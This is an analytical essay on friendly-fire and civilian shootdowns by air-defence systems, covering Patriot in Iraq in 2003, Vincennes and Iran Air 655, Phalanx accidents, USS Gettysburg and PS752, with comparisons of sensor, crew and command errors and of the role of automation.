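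The pilot knew a ground radar was tracking the aircraft, but the warning may not have shown whose radar it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot might have taken the radar for an Iraqi missile site and had done "the right thing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*.

Both sides relied on evidence that was a poor guide to whether the other was friendly. Patriot's computer infers an anti-radiation missile from a flight path, and a pilot infers an enemy missile battery from a radar signal. A battery must track an aircraft to classify it, but from the cockpit this tracking can be hard to distinguish from preparation for a launch. If the pilot follows the rules and responds with a HARM, the battery then faces a real anti-radiation missile, which its crew may shoot at in self-defence under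 their own rules.

The Patriot crew's actions are less clear. The Los Angeles Times described the radar lock as preparation for firing, whereas Central Command's statement mentioned only the lock. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gave an unofficial account in which the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, the F-16 pilot was the only person making decisions during the encounter, and the battery could have fired on the aircraft with nobody at the controls to stop it.

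The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not known the radar was American. Other pilots had little sympathy for the battery. "That's one radar they can't target us with any more," one F-16 pilot said, according to an article on the website Trench Art. The article also cites the military historian Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some released chaff (strips of material that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the airborne controllers for help.

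Turning or diving to escape a radar lock could make misidentification more likely, because the aircraft leaves the agreed routes, heights and speeds that mark it as friendly.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

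Patriot units were already having trouble with false tracks. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, saw symbols for incoming ballistic missiles appear when no missile existed. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into the command post and shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

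The battalion reported the false tracks to higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. An internal Army report, which Riggs quotes, recorded the same problem at a battery in Jordan before the war. Nobody had passed that information to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala on their way back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later, which The Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected a missile, and its crew concluded that it was heading for them and the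 troops they were protecting.

Each report made the operators at all three sites more confident. The control centre then ordered the second battery to "launch status", and two interceptors launched, according to the passage NBC News quotes in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command also said that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not say how.

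According to Hawley, the tactical director in the control centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending the battery to prepare to engage. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that qualified as a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

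The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered a launch, but the passage quoted by NBC News mentions only an order to go to launch status, which fits Hawley's account better.

The order took the launchers off standby, so the system, which until then would not have shot without human action, would now shoot unless somebody intervened. The safeguard required a person to approve the use of a launcher but not a particular target. In semi-automatic mode, the crew would still have had to decide separately about the track after the same order.

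The Patriot crew had very little time to intervene after the launch. White radioed that he could see the missiles and tried to evade them, but they hit in less than ten seconds, according to his father. An Army board nevertheless recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight bias. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

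#### A wrong label or a false track

The published accounts disagree about what was on the screens. Central Command said operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile, which implies that the radars were following the F/A-18 and the computer or crew mislabeled it. Hawley says the ballistic missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The PAC-3 interceptors switched on their seekers as they approached the predicted position, found no missile there, and homed in on the F/A-18 nearby.

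If the computer mislabelled a real aircraft, better criteria or an IFF reply might have corrected the error. If the track was false, an IFF query aimed at it would have received no reply, just as a query to a missile would, even if the F/A-18's transponder was working properly. Removing the interference or checking whether anything was there would then have been better protection.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, proposed a mechanism that could connect the two accounts. A radar calculates an object's position from the signals the object reflects. When batteries stand close together, one battery's radar may pick up another's signals and calculate the position of an object that does not exist. The computer may then associate this false object with a real aircraft nearby. Postol told MIT Technology Review, for *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), that this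 may have happened in both shootdowns. He also suspected a fault in the interceptors' homing, because they had changed course considerably to reach the aircraft. These are an outside expert's inferences, but the part about interference agrees with Hawley's later explanation of the F/A-18 shootdown.

Interference would also explain why agreement between the batteries was poor evidence. If the same interference causes both warnings, the second adds almost no evidence, but the operators may feel as confident as if they had two independent confirmations.

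The false track was also unusually convincing. Riggs's sources said that several batteries appeared to be tracking it, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact at the battery that fired. Patriot crews relied on such predictions both to fire and to hold fire. A Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews let six real Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land.

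#### The battery that waited

White's wingman was nearly shot down too, according to the same sources. A battery about 100 miles further south saw the second F/A-18's classification change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were further back, so they had more time than the battery that killed White, and the apparent missile was not falling on them.

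This is the closest thing in the record to a comparison between a crew that fired and a crew that waited. It suggests that a check could work when there was time for one. But Riggs had left the battalion by then and relied on unnamed sources, so this account is weaker evidence than what Riggs saw in Kuwait.

The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw 15 ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the control centre and had authority to fire, but the officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers were right not to fire, but the same distrust would have been dangerous in a real missile attack.

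After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get an answer. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Commanders also barred crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art.

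### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. The board also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

The first was combat identification, especially the encrypted Mode 4 IFF. The board was puzzled that poor results in exercises had never led to a lasting repair. It wanted the armed forces to fix Mode 4 and create safe return corridors, where returning aircraft would have extra protection from their own side's missiles.

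The second problem was poor situational awareness. Patriot, the Aegis warships and the AWACS radar aircraft did not routinely share data or work out which of their tracks belonged to the same object. A Patriot battery's closest link was to its battalion headquarters, and in Iraq even that was sometimes weak. This description fits the battery that shot down the Tornado. The sites involved in the F/A-18 shootdown, however, were in contact with one another, and their reports reinforced a mistake. Better links would have helped there only if they had brought in evidence from a source that did not share the error.

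The third shortfall was that Patriot's operation, including its protocols, displays and software, suited heavy missile attacks better than the mostly friendly air traffic over Iraq. The board proposed giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

Hawley quotes two unclassified passages from the full report that are more specific. The board wanted Patriot to move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, with operators controlling the engagement process. It also wanted training to include confusing scenarios and surprises.

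More human control would have made the most difference in the F/A-18 shootdown because, if Hawley's account is right, nobody meant to fire at that moment. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire. They had a minute and the authority to refuse, but no information that contradicted the symbol on their screen. An extra manual step would not have changed much without better data and training.

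### Competing explanations

Explanations of the shootdowns emphasise different causes. Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder. Coyle blamed the software and doubted that Raytheon understood it well enough. Raytheon replied that two of the main shortfalls, identification and situational awareness, were not limited to Patriot. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, pointed to deployment, since the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), named training and the poor fit between different forces' systems as possible factors. Hawley's study of the crews, discussed later, emphasises training and misplaced trust.

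To compare these explanations fairly, we can ask whether removing each problem would have saved the aircraft. The answers for the Tornado mostly follow the British board's findings, while those for the F/A-18 are inferences from the published accounts.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF reply | Yes | Doubtful if the track was false |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably | No, the label was ballistic missile |
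| No interference between radars | Probably not, since the flight path explains the label | Yes, on Hawley's account |
| Better links to other units | Likely | Only with independent data |
| Longer wait before firing | Probably | Possibly |
| Separate order required for each shot | Doubtful, as the crew chose to fire | Possibly |
| Tighter rules on self-defence | Yes, if they required a further check | Doubtful, as ballistic missiles were Patriot's main task |

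IFF failure is a strong explanation for the Tornado shootdown but a weak one for the F/A-18. Software contributed to both. In the Tornado's case, it correctly applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, but those criteria were too broad. The F/A-18 was probably shot down because of a false track, which tighter criteria would not have prevented.

Training matters in both cases, but its effect is harder to establish. Better training might have led the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to wait, and it might have reminded the tactical director what "ready" meant in automatic mode. It could not have supplied the missing data link or stopped the interference. Crews who had heard about the false tracks in Jordan might have been more suspicious, though the battalion that shot down White's aircraft had seen many false tracks itself.

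Under the rules of engagement, the computer's mistaken missile label and a missing IFF reply were enough to permit firing on the Tornado, although the two were not independent. A rule requiring confirmation from an independent source would probably have saved the aircraft, but it would also have left an isolated battery unable to defend itself against a real anti-radiation missile whenever confirmation did not come in time. The British board criticised the rules but did not propose a replacement in its published summary.

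Several facts that would help settle these disagreements remain secret or lost. The Army boards' reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified. The public summaries do not give the numerical criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so outsiders cannot calculate how many ordinary landings would have met them. Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion involved were working. If so, even investigators with full access may have had to rely heavily on witnesses.

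The summaries also don't include the number of friendly aircraft that Patriot systems classified as missiles but did not shoot at. Riggs describes hundreds of false missile tracks, but many of them may have had no aircraft nearby. Without that number, it is unclear whether Patriot rarely misclassified aircraft, or did so often and crews and commanders caught the error every time except in the two shootdowns.

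## Warships that fired on the wrong target

In 1988, the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded its radar tracks, IFF replies and the operators' button presses second by second. These records were far better than those for the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, for which Army investigators may have had no working data recorder. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) compared the Aegis recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings contradicted the testimony on the aircraft's altitude, speed and identity.

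### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, which had fired on its helicopter. The ship crossed into Iranian territorial waters during the fight. When one of its guns jammed, it turned hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire on the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information centre, where the crew runs the ship's weapons.

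Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47 GMT, 27 minutes late. The airport is also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The flight's route led towards Vincennes. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 nautical miles (15 km) from the cruiser, just over seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
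|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when the captain decided to fire | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode 3, code 6760 | Mode 2, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Path | Inside the civilian air corridor | Off the usual airliner route and moving into an attack position |

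#### How an airliner became an F-14

Civilian and military aircraft both use IFF Mode 3, but only military aircraft use Mode 2. Fogarty traced the Mode 2 reply to how one operator used the equipment. The operator selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved towards the ship, but the area from which the IFF set accepted replies stayed over the airfield, because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered.

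The operator saw the code on a separate IFF display and announced a possible F-14. Aegis never attached a Mode 2 reply to the track, but people repeated the announcement over the internal voice circuits, and one of them added an F-14 label to the large display. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

A sailor had also checked the published flight schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

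The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the senior officers, began calling out falling altitudes, although the coordinator's console showed a climb. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude, or read out falling ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. Memory also contributed, since the 7,800 feet that one controller recalled was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

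The ship's own timeline contains another possible source of confusion, at least about the airliner's speed. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using. Soon afterwards, a British ship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away. A Vincennes operator briefly selected that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots, close to the speed crew members later remembered for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not exclude confusion over the old number, though there is no direct evidence that it misled anyone.

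Rogers could not easily have noticed that the altitude reports were false. The large screens showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on small readouts at the consoles, which Rogers left to operators with more training in reading them. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had one directly in front of him but did not check it. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," and explained that the people reporting had been reliable before.

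The crew trusted one another instead of the computer, which had the correct altitude. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

#### Why the captain judged it self-defence

The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent attack. Rogers therefore did not have to identify the aircraft if it appeared to be about to attack. Supplementary orders for the region stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, commanders had also clarified their captains' authority to fire first.

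Rogers had several reasons to expect an attack. The aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle with Iranian forces, was heading straight for the ship, and did not answer warnings. Intelligence reports had predicted an attack around the 4 July holiday, and an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west was in a position to supply targeting information. Reports that the aircraft was an F-14, descending and speeding up, seemed to confirm the threat.

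Much of this evidence fitted an airliner just as well. The clearest example is the unanswered warnings, which could not help tell an airliner from a fighter if both were equally likely to stay silent. Vincennes sent some on a military distress frequency, although the briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. It sent others on the international distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy during the climb to monitor it. The warnings addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline crew might not have realised the warnings were meant for them.

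At about 06:54, the pilot made a routine position report to air traffic control. Each US ship in the Gulf had only one radio that could receive civilian frequencies. Crews kept it on the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour.

The aircraft's distance from the centre of its corridor was also weak evidence. The corridor was 20 nautical miles wide, and the airliner was a little over 3 miles from the centre, well inside it. But the air-threat adviser's display showed the corridor as a single line, and the crew had usually seen airliners fly along the middle.

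Recent experience may have led the crew to overestimate the chance that an aircraft was military. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, compared with about one F-14 patrol a day over the previous week and some flights by older fighters. But in the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew used to this pattern would expect the next aircraft they challenged to be military, even though airliners made up most of the traffic.

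Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. He had permission to shoot at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. An F-14 might carry Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and the cruiser's own missiles became less effective inside 10. As the aircraft neared that distance, Rogers judged that he could wait no longer.

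The captain of Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes, saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. Its course would take it past his ship, it was not emitting radar signals, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much against a ship. Two sailors on Sides recognised it as a scheduled airline flight. They said they told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. Comparing the two captains is useful but not quite fair to Rogers, because the aircraft was not flying toward Sides, and Sides was not in a gun battle. The Patriot battery that waited in 2003 also appeared to be in less danger than the one that fired.

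#### Would correct reports have saved the airliner?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about why Rogers fired. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single error had decided the outcome. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still attack, and that without the F-14 label the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile".

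If Crowe was right, the airliner could have been shot down under the same rules and in the same situation even if the reports had been accurate. Local instructions required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist later ordered corrected. But Rogers had already held fire at 20 nautical miles because one expected sign of an attack was missing. A report that the aircraft was still climbing might have made him hesitate again, though he had less than two minutes before it would have reached the ship.

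Rogers fired by turning a key, so a human made the decision to shoot. Crowe noted that nobody had claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. The officer at the air-warfare console repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and another operator requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before authorisation was given. The missiles left 17 seconds after Rogers turned the key. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode but could not shoot because "hold fire" was switched on.

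The errors persisted after the shootdown. The Vincennes crew reported that they had destroyed an F-14, and Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by US personnel and held Iran partly responsible because it let the airliner fly near a battle. Investigators did fault one officer for not verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. In a memorandum attached to the official copy of the report, the Defense Secretary ordered an officer's censure withdrawn.

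The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, sent its own fact-finding team. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) records that the airliner's crew were qualified and that nothing suggested they were unfit to fly. In March 1989, ICAO's governing council attributed the shootdown to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". Iran had asked the council to condemn the United States and recognise an international crime, but the council's resolution did neither, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). In a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, Iran argued that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace.

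### Two Phalanx accidents

Phalanx, the close-in gun that selects targets mainly by speed and heading, was involved in two less well-documented accidents in the 1990s.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri released chaff to draw the missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was a few kilometres away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. In the usual account, the gun fired at the chaff, and four of its rounds hit Missouri without killing anyone.

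If this account is correct, the gun worked as programmed and still hit a friendly ship. It checks a target's speed and heading, but not what lies behind the target in the line of fire. The crew had to protect Missouri by blocking fire in its direction or by taking the gun out of automatic mode.

It is less clear why chaff would have qualified as a target. Chaff slows quickly after release and drifts with the wind, so a minimum speed setting should normally exclude it. The settings may have been unusually broad, the radar may have combined several reflections into a false track, or someone may have fired by mistake.

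The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during a Pacific exercise in June 1996. The A-6 was towing a gunnery target, and the ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 was clear of the gun's firing zone.

A tow aircraft and its target approach a ship along much the same path at the same speed, so a test of speed and heading cannot distinguish them. The exercise was safe only if the crew did not let the gun fire until it could no longer reach the aircraft, and they had no reason to hurry because no missile was incoming.

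### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Both crew members of the destroyed jet ejected and survived. Gettysburg's crew lacked much of the information that would have identified the jets, whereas the Vincennes crew had correct data but overlooked it.

Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. Truman's aircraft had just made their first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. In the preceding hours, the carrier group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Was Downed By Friendly Fire As Jets Were About To Land*, so the crew had good reason to expect more attacks.

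The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later. A summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), listed three contributing causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge mistakes firmly enough.

Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strike, and many in its combat information centre did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

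#### How the jets lost their identity

Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a friendly aircraft, and most of them were failing.

- **Data link.** Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities, went down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT. It had been unreliable for weeks.
- **IFF.** The system sometimes displayed old replies, omitted replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode, or failed to match its results with a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft.
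- **Radar.** The crew reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots. An airborne radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.
- **Voice reports.** Some messages about returning aircraft went unacknowledged.

The IFF fault was especially dangerous because the watch crew did not know about it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Suppose 20 friendly jets and two missiles approach in one night. If IFF identifies every jet, any track that does not reply is a missile. If it fails for half the jets, ten jets and two missiles do not reply, so only one in six of the silent tracks is a missile. A crew that wrongly thinks the system is working will treat all 12 as missiles.

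Commanders added to the confusion by making a late decision to reassign some strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. The change so surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, that he called his superiors to voice concern. The cruiser's watch was also changing shifts as the aircraft returned, according to The Aviationist.

By the time the two jets approached Truman to land, observers on Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft were already back, Air Force Times reported. The cruiser's crew had labelled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly" and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. With no friendly aircraft expected, anything flying towards the carrier looked hostile, although a jet also has to fly towards the carrier to land.

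#### Two shots and no order to stop

Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. The crew of the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, thought the cruiser was shooting at a drone until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit.

The crew of the other jet saw the explosion and then a second missile coming at them. The pilot accelerated and was about to eject when the missile's motor burned out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea. Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

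Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Members of the strike group's staff began to realise what was happening, and a military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile. Yet for almost five minutes the group's battle watch captain, who oversaw the fighting on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. On Gettysburg, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, according to The War Zone.

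The two launches were so close together that only an almost immediate order could have prevented the second. Most of the five-minute delay therefore made no difference to the aircraft already under fire, but the delay left the third jet without any protective order from higher command. Gettysburg's crew did not fire again, though the watch captain had done nothing to prevent it.

Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the group's system as "command by negation" in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Subordinate commanders act on their own judgement unless a superior stops them. A watch captain therefore acts much like an operator supervising a weapon in automatic mode, since in both cases the shot goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing.

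#### How much of the firing was automatic

The investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision and concluded that it was wrong given all the information available to him. They also concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it. The published findings therefore do not support the idea that Aegis chose the jets and fired by itself.

Automation mattered more in identifying the jets. Eyer, who wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources, says Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it receives a friendly reply. This safeguard works only when the reply reaches the weapon system. Eyer adds that the ships were under orders to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly, so the orders also did not protect an aircraft whose reply did not arrive.

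Eyer also says that an operator had received a friendly Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted radar coverage. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier announced over the radio that the jet was friendly but did not persist.

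The official findings support parts of this account, including the reduced radar coverage, the unreliable IFF and the lack of forceful backup. The claim about stuck messages comes from Eyer's sources. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem extended across the surface fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis since the incident.

Accounts differ on how much to blame the equipment. The Aviationist reported that no mechanical failure contributed, but also listed the IFF and radar malfunctions among the causes. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reported that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. Eyer puts more weight on software faults that nobody had told the crew about.

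Captain Hodges could not allow for software faults he had never heard of. But the IFF and the data link had failed often enough during the deployment to give the crew reason to doubt that a missing IFF reply meant an aircraft was hostile. The strike group had left a series of IFF problems largely unaddressed, which made a mistake likely. The crew was unprepared for one because information about failures did not reach the people who needed it. The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025.

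### Where the errors arose

The table separates faults in the data from mistakes in interpreting or supervising it.

| Case | Sensor or data link | Classification | Crew | Command | What released the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Radar correct, stray IFF reply | Airliner labelled an F-14 | False reports of a descent, not checked | Every track from Iran assumed hostile | Captain turned a key |
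| Jarrett, 1991 | Radar reflections from chaff | Chaff apparently accepted as a missile | Gun left in automatic mode near a friendly ship | Not established | Gun fired automatically, in the usual account |
| Yugiri, 1996 | No known fault | Gun locked on to the tow aircraft | Order to fire came too early | Not established | Officer's order |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF, data link and radar coverage degraded | Jets labelled unknown, then taken for missiles | Belief that all aircraft had landed | Little joint training, no order to stop | Captain's decision |

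The crew made the main error on Vincennes. The radar showed the airliner climbing, so a more accurate one would not have helped. Crowe's suggestion to display "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen suited the problem better. On Gettysburg, a clearer display would have done little because identity information was missing. Repairing the IFF and telling the crew about its failures would have helped more.

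Yugiri was also mainly a crew error. The gun could not distinguish the A-6 from the target, but a correctly timed order would have kept the aircraft safe. Jarrett is the only one of the four incidents in which the weapon apparently fired without a human order for that shot. If the usual account is right, the classification was wrong and the crew had left themselves little chance to correct it.

Command decisions on both cruisers contributed to the mistakes by making crews more likely to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile. The crew of the German frigate Hessen made a similar inference in the Red Sea in February 2024, when they fired two missiles at an American drone they could not identify. Both missed because of a technical error, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*. Treating unidentified aircraft as hostile protects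 a ship from an attacker that stays silent, but it can endanger friendly or civilian aircraft when the means of recognising them fail.

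## Civilians hit by air defences on land

In January 2020, Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. In December 2024, an Azerbaijani airliner crashed with damage typical of a missile strike, killing 38. In March 2026, an explosion in Bahrain injured 32 people as a Patriot interceptor flew over their homes.

An air-defence unit can harm civilians by mistaking an airliner for a threat, as USS Vincennes did with Iran Air 655. It can also harm them by firing at a real threat, because an interceptor carries explosives and fuel over people on the ground. Better identification protects airliners but does little for the people below an interception.

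The evidence about automation is weak in all three cases. Investigators could follow individual button presses on the Vincennes, but no government has published the recordings from the launchers on land. For the Azerbaijani airliner and the Bahrain explosion, it is not publicly known whether the weapon was in automatic mode.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by US forces, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Expecting a counterstrike, Iran's Revolutionary Guards put their air defences on the highest alert and moved mobile launchers to positions around Tehran. One was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and missiles and a crew of three or four. Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off from Tehran's international airport at 06:12 and flew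 towards the Tor-M1.

A Canadian government team reviewed the shootdown using public sources and classified intelligence for Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The team inferred from the launchers' positions that Iranian commanders expected attacks near the airport. The crew also had reason to fear for themselves, since attackers usually strike air-defence launchers first. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said units had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

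The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a chain of four errors: the crew misaligned the launcher, a message to the coordination centre did not get through, the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, and he fired without an order. Canada accepted much of this sequence but not Iran's explanation for it.

| Iran's account | Canada's assessment |
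|---|---|
| The crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 and left it misaligned by 105 degrees | Misalignment likely, though so short a move would not normally cause it |
| The launcher stayed on standby until 06:07 | Not credible during a high alert |
| The operator reported the target, but the message failed | Unconfirmed, with overloaded communications more likely than jamming |
| The operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target | Likely |
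| The operator fired without approval | No contrary information |
| The operator's errors caused the shootdown | Rejected, because commanders and senior officials also failed |

#### What the wrong heading changed

The launcher's display shows directions relative to north, so if its north reference is wrong, every object appears in the wrong compass direction. Iran's 2020 report put the error at 107 degrees, which investigators later corrected to 105. The airliner was south-east of the launcher, on a bearing of 143 degrees, but the operator saw it at 250 degrees, roughly the direction of Iraq.

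Flight 752 was in fact approaching the launcher when it was detected. Its true course was 309 degrees, only 14 degrees off a straight line to the launcher. On that course, it would have passed the launcher at about a quarter of the distance at which it was first detected. A correctly aligned display would also have shown an approaching object, but one coming from the airport.

Missile experts whom the Canadian team consulted said the misalignment should not have affected the airliner's apparent speed or climb either. An object climbing at an airliner's speed does not closely resemble an incoming cruise missile. However, the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude, so it is unclear how obvious the climb was.

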